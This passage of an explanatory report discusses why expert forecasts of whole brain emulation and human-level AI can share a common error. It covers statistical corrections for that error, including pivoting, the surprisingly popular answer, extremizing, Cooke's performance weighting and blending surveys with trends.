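| Everything takes twice as long | 2066 | 2106 | 2226 |
| Everything takes half as long | 2035 | 2045 | 2075 |

One error can make all three forecasts too early. Suppose respondents assume that a brain's wiring is enough to emulate it, but researchers also have to discover how certain molecules control a neuron's behaviour. If that takes 20 years and the same rules apply to every species, all three dates slip by 20 years. If researchers instead have to measure those molecules in every neuron, the work grows with the size of the brain, and the human date slips much further than the worm's.

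If shared error is as large as in the earlier worked example, where it typically multiplies or divides a wait by 1.65, the 95% interval for the wait until a human emulation would be about 38 to 270 years, or from 2062 to 2294. The dates from Sandberg and Metaculus both fall within this interval, so even a gap of 50 or 60 years between them is no larger than one would expect from people guessing at the same unknowns.

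### Past projects and the state of the field

The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to build a digital simulation of a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with roughly €1 billion for a decade, later took up related goals. Schons credits the effort with useful tools and data but says that several of its original goals proved harder than expected. One of Blue Brain's published models has 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the roughly 210 million that Schons's figures imply for a rat.

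This is a reason to discount ambitious plans, but it is weak evidence about surveys. The two projects shared goals, so they count as little more than one case. People asking for a large budget also have a motive to promise a lot that anonymous survey respondents don't have.

Critics also point out that researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still can't produce a convincing digital worm. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons. This reasonably explains the delay, but it also shows that researchers can do little with a wiring diagram alone.

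Results for other small animals are more encouraging. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley published a model built from the wiring of the fruit fly's whole brain, about 140,000 neurons. It reproduced how the brain responds to sugar and some of the activity behind feeding and grooming. However, most of the model's neurons were silent during these tests, and it couldn't learn or fly. No one has mapped the complete wiring of a mouse or human brain.

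Schons expects an accurate emulation of a small brain, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic dates are the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human. He allows ten extra years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which puts his latest human date at the end of the century. Even that date is earlier than the neuroscientists' median. He knows the technology better than most of them do, but people who devote their time to emulation are more likely to expect it soon. His human dates are also for a generic brain pieced together from several people's data, which is easier than copying one person with all their memories.

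### Whether forecasters allowed for help from AI

AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task, including neuroscience, better than people by 2042. If both groups of experts are right, such machines would have more than 80 years to work on human emulation before the chance of achieving it reached 50%.

The neuroscientists may have expected slower progress in AI, thought that experiments would remain slow whoever ran them, or not considered AI's effect on research at all. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues don't report asking about this effect, so we can't tell from the dates which explanation is right. If most respondents extrapolated from the normal pace of laboratory work, they share a blind spot that could make all of their dates too late.

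The other forecasts differ on this point. Sandberg's model doesn't include any effect of AI on neuroscience. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence, so they presumably expect capable AI before a human emulation. Some experts in Caviola and Saad's survey wrote that human-level AI would make digital minds much easier to create, and some also expected emulation to remain distant.

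Schons doubts that AI will bring his dates forward much. Emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, and many of them require people to handle tissue at a speed set by chemistry. Suppose a project needs 10 years of computer work followed by 30 years of laboratory work. If AI makes the computer work a hundred times faster, the project still takes about 30 years. But if AI and robots also double the speed of the laboratory work, it takes about 15. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far AI can speed up physical experiments. PATHFINDER doesn't help settle it, because proofreading was already computer work.

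### Results that would expose a shared error early

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and at most about 5,000 including overlapping fields. The 2023 AI survey alone had 2,778 respondents. With so few specialists, a survey of neuroscientists mostly reaches people who know about neurons but have no special knowledge of microscope prices or computer memory. Emulation forecasters also get much less feedback than AI forecasters. AI researchers see new test results every few weeks, while someone who predicted a worm emulation for 2045 may have to wait twenty years to learn whether the prediction was right. There are hardly any old emulation forecasts to score, and no repeated surveys to show how opinions change.

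A worm emulation would be the earliest check on the neuroscientists' dates. It would have to pass something like the "embodied" Turing test that Schons describes, in which a virtual animal's behaviour is indistinguishable from a recording of the real one. All current models fail. The median neuroscientist gave a worm emulation a 10% chance by 2035. If all the waits were half as long as the neuroscientists estimated, the chance would be 50%. For a reader who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, a worm emulation by 2035 would raise the probability of the shorter waits to 83%, while the lack of one would raise the probability of the original dates to 64%. Success would be stronger evidence than failure, especially since the worm's movements may delay its emulation for reasons that don't apply to other animals.

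The reason for an early worm emulation would affect how much sooner to expect a human one. If the worm emulation came in 2035 because one general discovery arrived ten years sooner than expected, the forecast for human emulation would move from 2125 to 2115. If it came in 2035 because all of the work was going twice as fast, the human forecast would move to about 2075.

Zebrafish could show whether function follows from structure decades before anybody scans a human brain. Researchers at Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google have recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain. Schons reports that they expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026. They could then test whether a model built from the wiring predicts activity that wasn't used to build it. Accurate predictions would be encouraging for emulation of any species. If the predictions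 failed until researchers added molecular data, that would count against the assumption that wiring is enough.

Sandberg points out that if computing power is the last obstacle, emulations of small animals should appear well before a human one, because they need less of it. If the last obstacle is instead understanding the brain, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years of no apparent progress, and small-animal emulations may give little warning of a human one.

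## Ways to correct a survey for shared error

If a worm emulation appears in 2035, neuroscientists will learn that their predicted dates were probably too late. Anyone who has to plan before then needs a way to correct the survey without knowing the outcome. Researchers have proposed several corrections, most of which adjust the date or the range around it based on an assumption about what the respondents know. Because these assumptions differ, two corrections can move the same survey's estimate in opposite directions.

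### Widening the range by the size of past misses

The simplest correction is to keep the survey's date and widen the range around it. In a large survey, nearly all of that width depends on τ, the typical size of the shared error. To estimate τ from old surveys with known outcomes, one takes the natural logarithm of the actual wait divided by the forecast wait for each survey, then the square root of the average squared logarithm. This estimate also includes a little individual error, but with hundreds of respondents it is too small to matter.

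Three of the forecasts from earlier sections have outcomes that fit this calculation:

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Logarithm of the ratio | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine for the general public | 15 months | 10 months | −0.41 | 0.16 |
| Wind-power costs expected by 2030 | 16 years | 5 years | −1.16 | 1.35 |
| AI that writes simple Python programs | 5 years | 2 years | −0.92 | 0.84 |

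The squares average 0.79, which gives a τ of 0.89. A typical survey in this tiny set was therefore wrong by a factor of about 2.4. For a new forecast of 20 years, the 95% range would run from about 3.5 to 114 years.

Past misses are a better guide to how wide the range should be than to which way the date should move. All three events in the table came early, with waits that were on average 44% as long as forecast. Correcting for that would turn a forecast of 20 years into about 9. But the table contains only things that happened, and most of the inventions that RAND's panel forecast in 1964 still hadn't arrived half a century later. Adding just one of them, with a forecast of 20 years and a wait of 50 years so far, leaves τ at 0.89 but changes the corrected forecast from 9 years to 13 or 14.

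Four cases are also far too few to estimate τ precisely. Even if their errors were independent and normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6. Fifty cases would narrow that range to about 0.75 to 1.1, but nobody has fifty scored surveys about technologies like human-level AI, and there are none about whole brain emulation.

Scored forecasts of quantities other than dates are a poor substitute for scored timeline forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament was wrong by a factor of 1.7 for the cost of hydrogen and 32 for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines captured. Converting these errors into years would require knowing when the cost of hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured will reach the forecast levels, which neither has done yet.

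### Asking respondents what the others will say

Asking respondents a second question can reveal shared error that doesn't show in the spread of their answers. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask respondents for their own estimate and for the average estimate they expect from everyone else, a method they call pivoting.

In a simple version of their model, all respondents know the same shared information, such as a review article that points to a wait of s years. Each also has some private evidence, which points to tᵢ years. Respondents give their private evidence a weight of λ, so that

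xᵢ = (1 − λ)s + λtᵢ

The errors in the private evidence cancel out in a large group, so its average is the true wait, T. The mean answer is therefore

x̄ = (1 − λ)s + λT

When respondents predict the other answers, they know that everyone has read the article. They don't know what private evidence the others have, and their best guess is that it points to their own estimate of the truth. The mean prediction is therefore

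z̄ = (1 − λ)s + λx̄

Subtracting the last equation from the one before it gives x̄ − z̄ = λ(T − x̄), and rearranging gives the pivoting rule:

T = x̄ + (x̄ − z̄)/λ

If the mean answer is 20 years, the mean prediction of others' answers is 24 and λ is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 20 − 4/0.5, or 12 years. These numbers fit the model if the article's estimate is 28 years and the private evidence averages 12. Respondents weight the two equally, which gives a mean answer of 20, but they expect the others to stay closer to the article.

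The result depends heavily on λ, which the organisers of a survey don't know:

| Weight on private evidence (λ) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 years |
| 0.8 | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 12 years |
| 0.25 | 4 years |
| 0.2 | 0 years |
| 0.1 | −20 years |

Palley and Soll's cautious solution, the minimal pivot, sets λ to 1, which makes the smallest correction the model allows. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues for doubling this correction, which gives 12 years in this example. In a large group, adding ψ times the gap x̄ − z̄ to the mean multiplies the original error by (1 − ψλ). If ψ is 2, that factor stays between −1 and 1 for every possible λ, so the correction can't make the estimate worse. A larger ψ can make it worse. If ψ is 4 and λ is 0.9, for example, the error becomes 2.6 times as large and in the opposite direction.

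Rilling tested the methods on twelve sets of questions about calories, grocery prices, coin flips, basketball games and general knowledge. The doubled correction beat the simple mean on all twelve. On calories, the typical error fell from 419 with the simple mean to 399 with the minimal pivot and 382 with the doubled correction. Rilling also used the known answers to calculate the best multiplier for each set. It ranged from 1.5 to 7.8, so no single value suits every survey. Even the best multiplier reduced the calorie error by only 16%, to 353, because most of the error was of a kind the method couldn't correct.

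In *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, Palley and Satopää (2023) proposed a related method that weights respondents differently depending on their predictions of their peers' answers. On nine of Rilling's twelve sets, its error fell between those of the two pivots.

In principle, pivoting can be used for dates, because Palley and Soll show that their model also covers positive, skewed quantities, which waiting times usually are. Pivoting also requires private evidence to be right on average, which is harder to satisfy. If laboratories publish their successes and hide their failures, outsiders' private evidence will also be biased towards early dates, and pivoting will move the estimate towards it. Respondents must also answer honestly. Gemmi and Valchev (2023) find in *Biased Surveys* that professional economic forecasters overreact to their own information and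 underreact to common information, apparently for strategic reasons. The bias was absent from forecasts made without strategic incentives, so it may matter less in an anonymous survey.

### What the digital minds survey shows about pivoting

Caviola and Saad's survey, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025), included a question of this kind. It asked experts for the chance that computers capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and then for the median answer they expected from others in their field. The last column below shows the minimal pivot applied to the published results.

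| Group | Median answer | Average prediction of that median | Minimal pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 50% | 32% | 68% |
| Digital minds research | 50.5% | 42% | 59% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 35% | 33.2% | 37% |
| Professional forecasters | 15% | 30.4% | about 0% |

The AI experts were more confident than they expected their peers to be, and the forecasters were less confident. Pivoting therefore widens the gap between the two groups from 35 percentage points to 68. Both groups were asked about the same event, so they can't both have private evidence that is right on average.

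These figures are only a rough test, because the rule needs means, the survey asked about medians, and there were just seven forecasters. The gap between answers and predictions may also have nothing to do with private evidence. Caviola and Saad suggest that respondents may have underestimated how many believers in early dates would take part, or that professional pressure keeps people from voicing such views, making them seem rarer than they are. If a survey attracts enthusiasts who don't realise how many other enthusiasts are answering, pivoting will exaggerate their enthusiasm.

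### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a simpler way to use the same pair of questions when the answer is yes or no. Respondents give their own answer and predict the percentage of others who will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted.

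Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outvoted. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia isn't the capital and 90% would if it is. People who know those figures but aren't sure which case is true will predict something between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60% yes, so "no" gets more votes than predicted, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it is correct.

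Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for questions about state capitals, at 48%, and only 14% for a set of general-knowledge questions. On the 290 questions for which Prelec and colleagues measured people's confidence, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

They also asked art professionals and laypeople to price 90 artworks, and the results show how shared knowledge can mislead a group. Most art is cheap, so people who don't recognise a work sensibly guess a low price. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the panel said so only 10% of the time. Each vote already reflected the knowledge that most art is cheap, so adding up the votes counted that knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular method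 in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

A timeline survey could ask experts whether a technology will exist by 2050. If 40% said yes but the experts had predicted that only 25% would, the method would choose yes. This would be a good choice if the minority knew of a decisive laboratory result, like the people who knew about Harrisburg in the earlier example. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer that best fits the evidence may be wrong when the evidence is incomplete. They suggest asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence", which makes the result a summary of that evidence rather than a reliable prediction.

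### Pushing the average towards certainty

Some researchers move an average probability closer to 0% or 100%, which they call extremizing. Whether this helps depends on how much of their information the forecasters have in common.

Three analysts start out thinking that an event has an even chance. Each then finds an independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the event will happen than if it won't, so each says 67%. Together, the three pieces multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2, to 8 to 1, so extremizing the average from 67% to 89% gives the right answer. If all three found the same piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 and 67% is already right.

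The expected Brier scores, where lower is better, show what a wrong assumption costs:

| | Average of 67% | Extremized to 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate pieces of evidence | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| One piece of evidence seen by all three | 0.22 | 0.27 |

If the analysts share their evidence, extremizing makes their forecast worse than saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) turns this into a general model, in which the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that averages are underconfident because they give too little weight to facts that only a few people know. It also argues that counting shared information too many times only partly explains why averages do badly. An average has to trade this overcounting against the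 underweighting of less widely known facts.

For a timeline survey, extremizing mainly narrows the range. A 50% chance stays at 50%, so the usual headline date doesn't move. But the 2023 AI survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and squaring the odds would cut that to about 1.2%. For people who start from an even chance, as the three analysts did, squaring the odds is right if the group holds the equivalent of two separate and equally strong pieces of evidence. If the respondents had mostly seen the same news, it would make the forecast overconfident. Nobody knows how much their evidence overlapped, so widening the range looks safer.

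### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed another approach, the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty accurately. Experts give low, middle and high estimates for the question of interest, assigning a 5% chance to the true value being below the low estimate and a 5% chance to it being above the high one. They do the same for test questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know.

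With 20 test questions, about one true answer should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit this pattern at least as badly by chance. A split of 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores about 0.97. A split of 5, 5, 5 and 5, where half the true answers fall outside the expert's range, scores about 0.00014. The model multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and usually drops experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. Calibration scores differ so much that an overconfident expert can't make up for a low one by giving narrow ranges.

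In 2021 Cooke and two colleagues reviewed studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 test questions. Combining the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights improved on a plain average of their medians by 46%, and weighting the distributions by performance improved on it by 65%. Much of the benefit therefore came from asking for full distributions and combining them, which requires no test questions.

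Robert Clemen questioned in 2008 how much performance weights add, because earlier checks had used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours the method. When he held back some questions for judging, the advantage was no longer clear. Later checks by Cooke and others, which also held back questions and covered more studies, again found that performance weights did better.

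Suitable test questions are hard to find for timeline surveys. AI researchers could forecast next year's test scores, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions showed no link to views about distant risks. Weighting also can't remove an error that all the experts share, because every weighted average will include it, but the test questions might expose it. If the true answer lies above everyone's high figure on eight questions out of twenty, the analyst has good reason to widen the group's range on the main question and perhaps to raise it.

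### Finding people who know different things

Forecasts improve most when a survey adds people whose errors are unrelated to those of existing respondents. Sarma and colleagues recommend including econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex systems researchers in AI forecasting to expose blind spots and challenge shared assumptions. They think learning whether experts disagree about facts, models or values matters more than getting them to agree.

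Recruiting such people isn't enough if they all look at the same forecasts before answering. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where users predict company earnings. Users who viewed more public information gave less weight to their private knowledge. This made their own forecasts more accurate but the group's average less accurate, because less of that knowledge reached it. In experiments that hid information for randomly chosen stocks and users, independent forecasts produced a better average. Estimize then switched to a "blind" system in November 2015. The organisers of a timeline survey can avoid showing earlier results, but they can't stop respondents from using results they have already seen.

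Letting varied people talk to one another afterwards may not help much either. Tausczik and Boons warn in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds* that online crowds, like the small groups of students choosing a president, may focus on what everybody already knows.

Another approach is to ask experts only about their own subfield. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked AI researchers how far theirs had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way, and most had seen no acceleration. At a constant pace, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated a date directly, and their combined answer was 45 years away.

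Hanson's question has the advantage of being about something people have watched for decades. But the person who converts the answers into a timeline adds the assumption that the pace will stay constant, and the result depends on it. If a field has covered 10% of the distance in twenty years and its pace now doubles every ten years, it will cover the rest in about 38 years, instead of the 180 that a constant pace implies.

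The result has also changed completely. Respondents to the 2023 AI survey answered a similar question, and their answers imply that, at a constant pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, slightly sooner than the direct forecast for HLMI. Faster progress since Hanson began asking is an obvious explanation. Hanson also asked people with long careers about a fixed twenty years, whereas the 2023 respondents described progress since they each started. Someone who started in 2017 would have seen only the recent, fast years.

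Neither version gives the date when machines will do everything, because that depends on the slowest area. If three areas need 10, 20 and 100 more years, the median is 20, but HLMI takes 100. Brain emulation also depends on its slowest part. A survey could ask microscope engineers about scanning, neuroscientists about modelling and chip designers about computing. If each group gave its part an even chance of being ready by 2070, and the parts were independent, the chance of having all three by then would be 12.5%.

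### Adding a trend from outside the survey

A measured trend adds evidence that doesn't depend on the respondents' judgement. Quantitative methods have predicted when things happen better than experts have, and the tournament's median forecast did no better than a simple trend rule, so it makes sense to use trends alongside expert surveys.

If the survey and the trend are equally reliable, a forecaster can average the logarithms of their estimates. The benefit depends on how closely their errors are correlated. In the example below, the survey estimate is 20 years, the trend estimate is 10 years, and each has a typical error of 0.9 on the log scale.

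| Forecast | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 20 years | 3 to 117 years |
| Both, with unrelated errors | 14 years | 4 to 49 years |
| Both, with an error correlation of 0.5 | 14 years | 3 to 65 years |

A correlation of 0.5 is quite plausible for AI, because many researchers form their views by looking at the same charts. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power give central estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2030s, earlier than the 2023 survey's estimate. They consider the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and these models stronger evidence than any one of them alone. But they say all the methods have significant limitations, and they want outsiders to challenge the models' core assumptions and compare the predictions with outcomes.

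Some inputs to an AI trend forecast are well supported: growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware, and the relationship between computing power and model performance has been fairly regular. The weakest step is usually the last, which infers the date of an event from the measured trend. Suppose AI can do software tasks that take a person three hours, and that length doubles every six months. In about three years it will do tasks that take a person a working month, and in just under five, tasks that take a working year. But the trend can't show whether a machine that can do a year of programming can also repair a roof, which HLMI would have to do.

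Trend forecasts also miss anything that changes the trend's pace, as the energy forecasts did when the whole sector sped up. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect sudden breaks in a trend as well as extend it. Experts may be more useful for saying whether money, data or electricity is about to run out than for giving dates, and forecasters can then adjust the trend for a stated reason. Trends help less with emulation, because changing the computing curve in Sandberg's model moves the date by half a century, and there is no comparable record of progress in understanding the brain.

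### Facts that no respondent has

None of these methods can recover information that no respondent has. For example, a technology might take 40 years because of an obstacle nobody has discovered. If experts say 20 years and expect their colleagues to say the same, the gap that pivoting relies on is zero, so the corrected estimate is still 20 years. No answer is surprisingly popular, and the experts who did best on the test questions know no more about the obstacle than the rest. Extremizing would make the group more confident in its mistake. Extrapolating a trend would also miss the obstacle, unless the obstacle had already begun to slow progress.

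A correction of zero is therefore not evidence that the shared error is zero. A range based on past misses partly allows for the obstacle, because earlier forecasters also ran into undiscovered obstacles and the estimate of τ includes their errors. With τ at 0.89, an arrival after 40 years falls well inside the range for a 20-year forecast.
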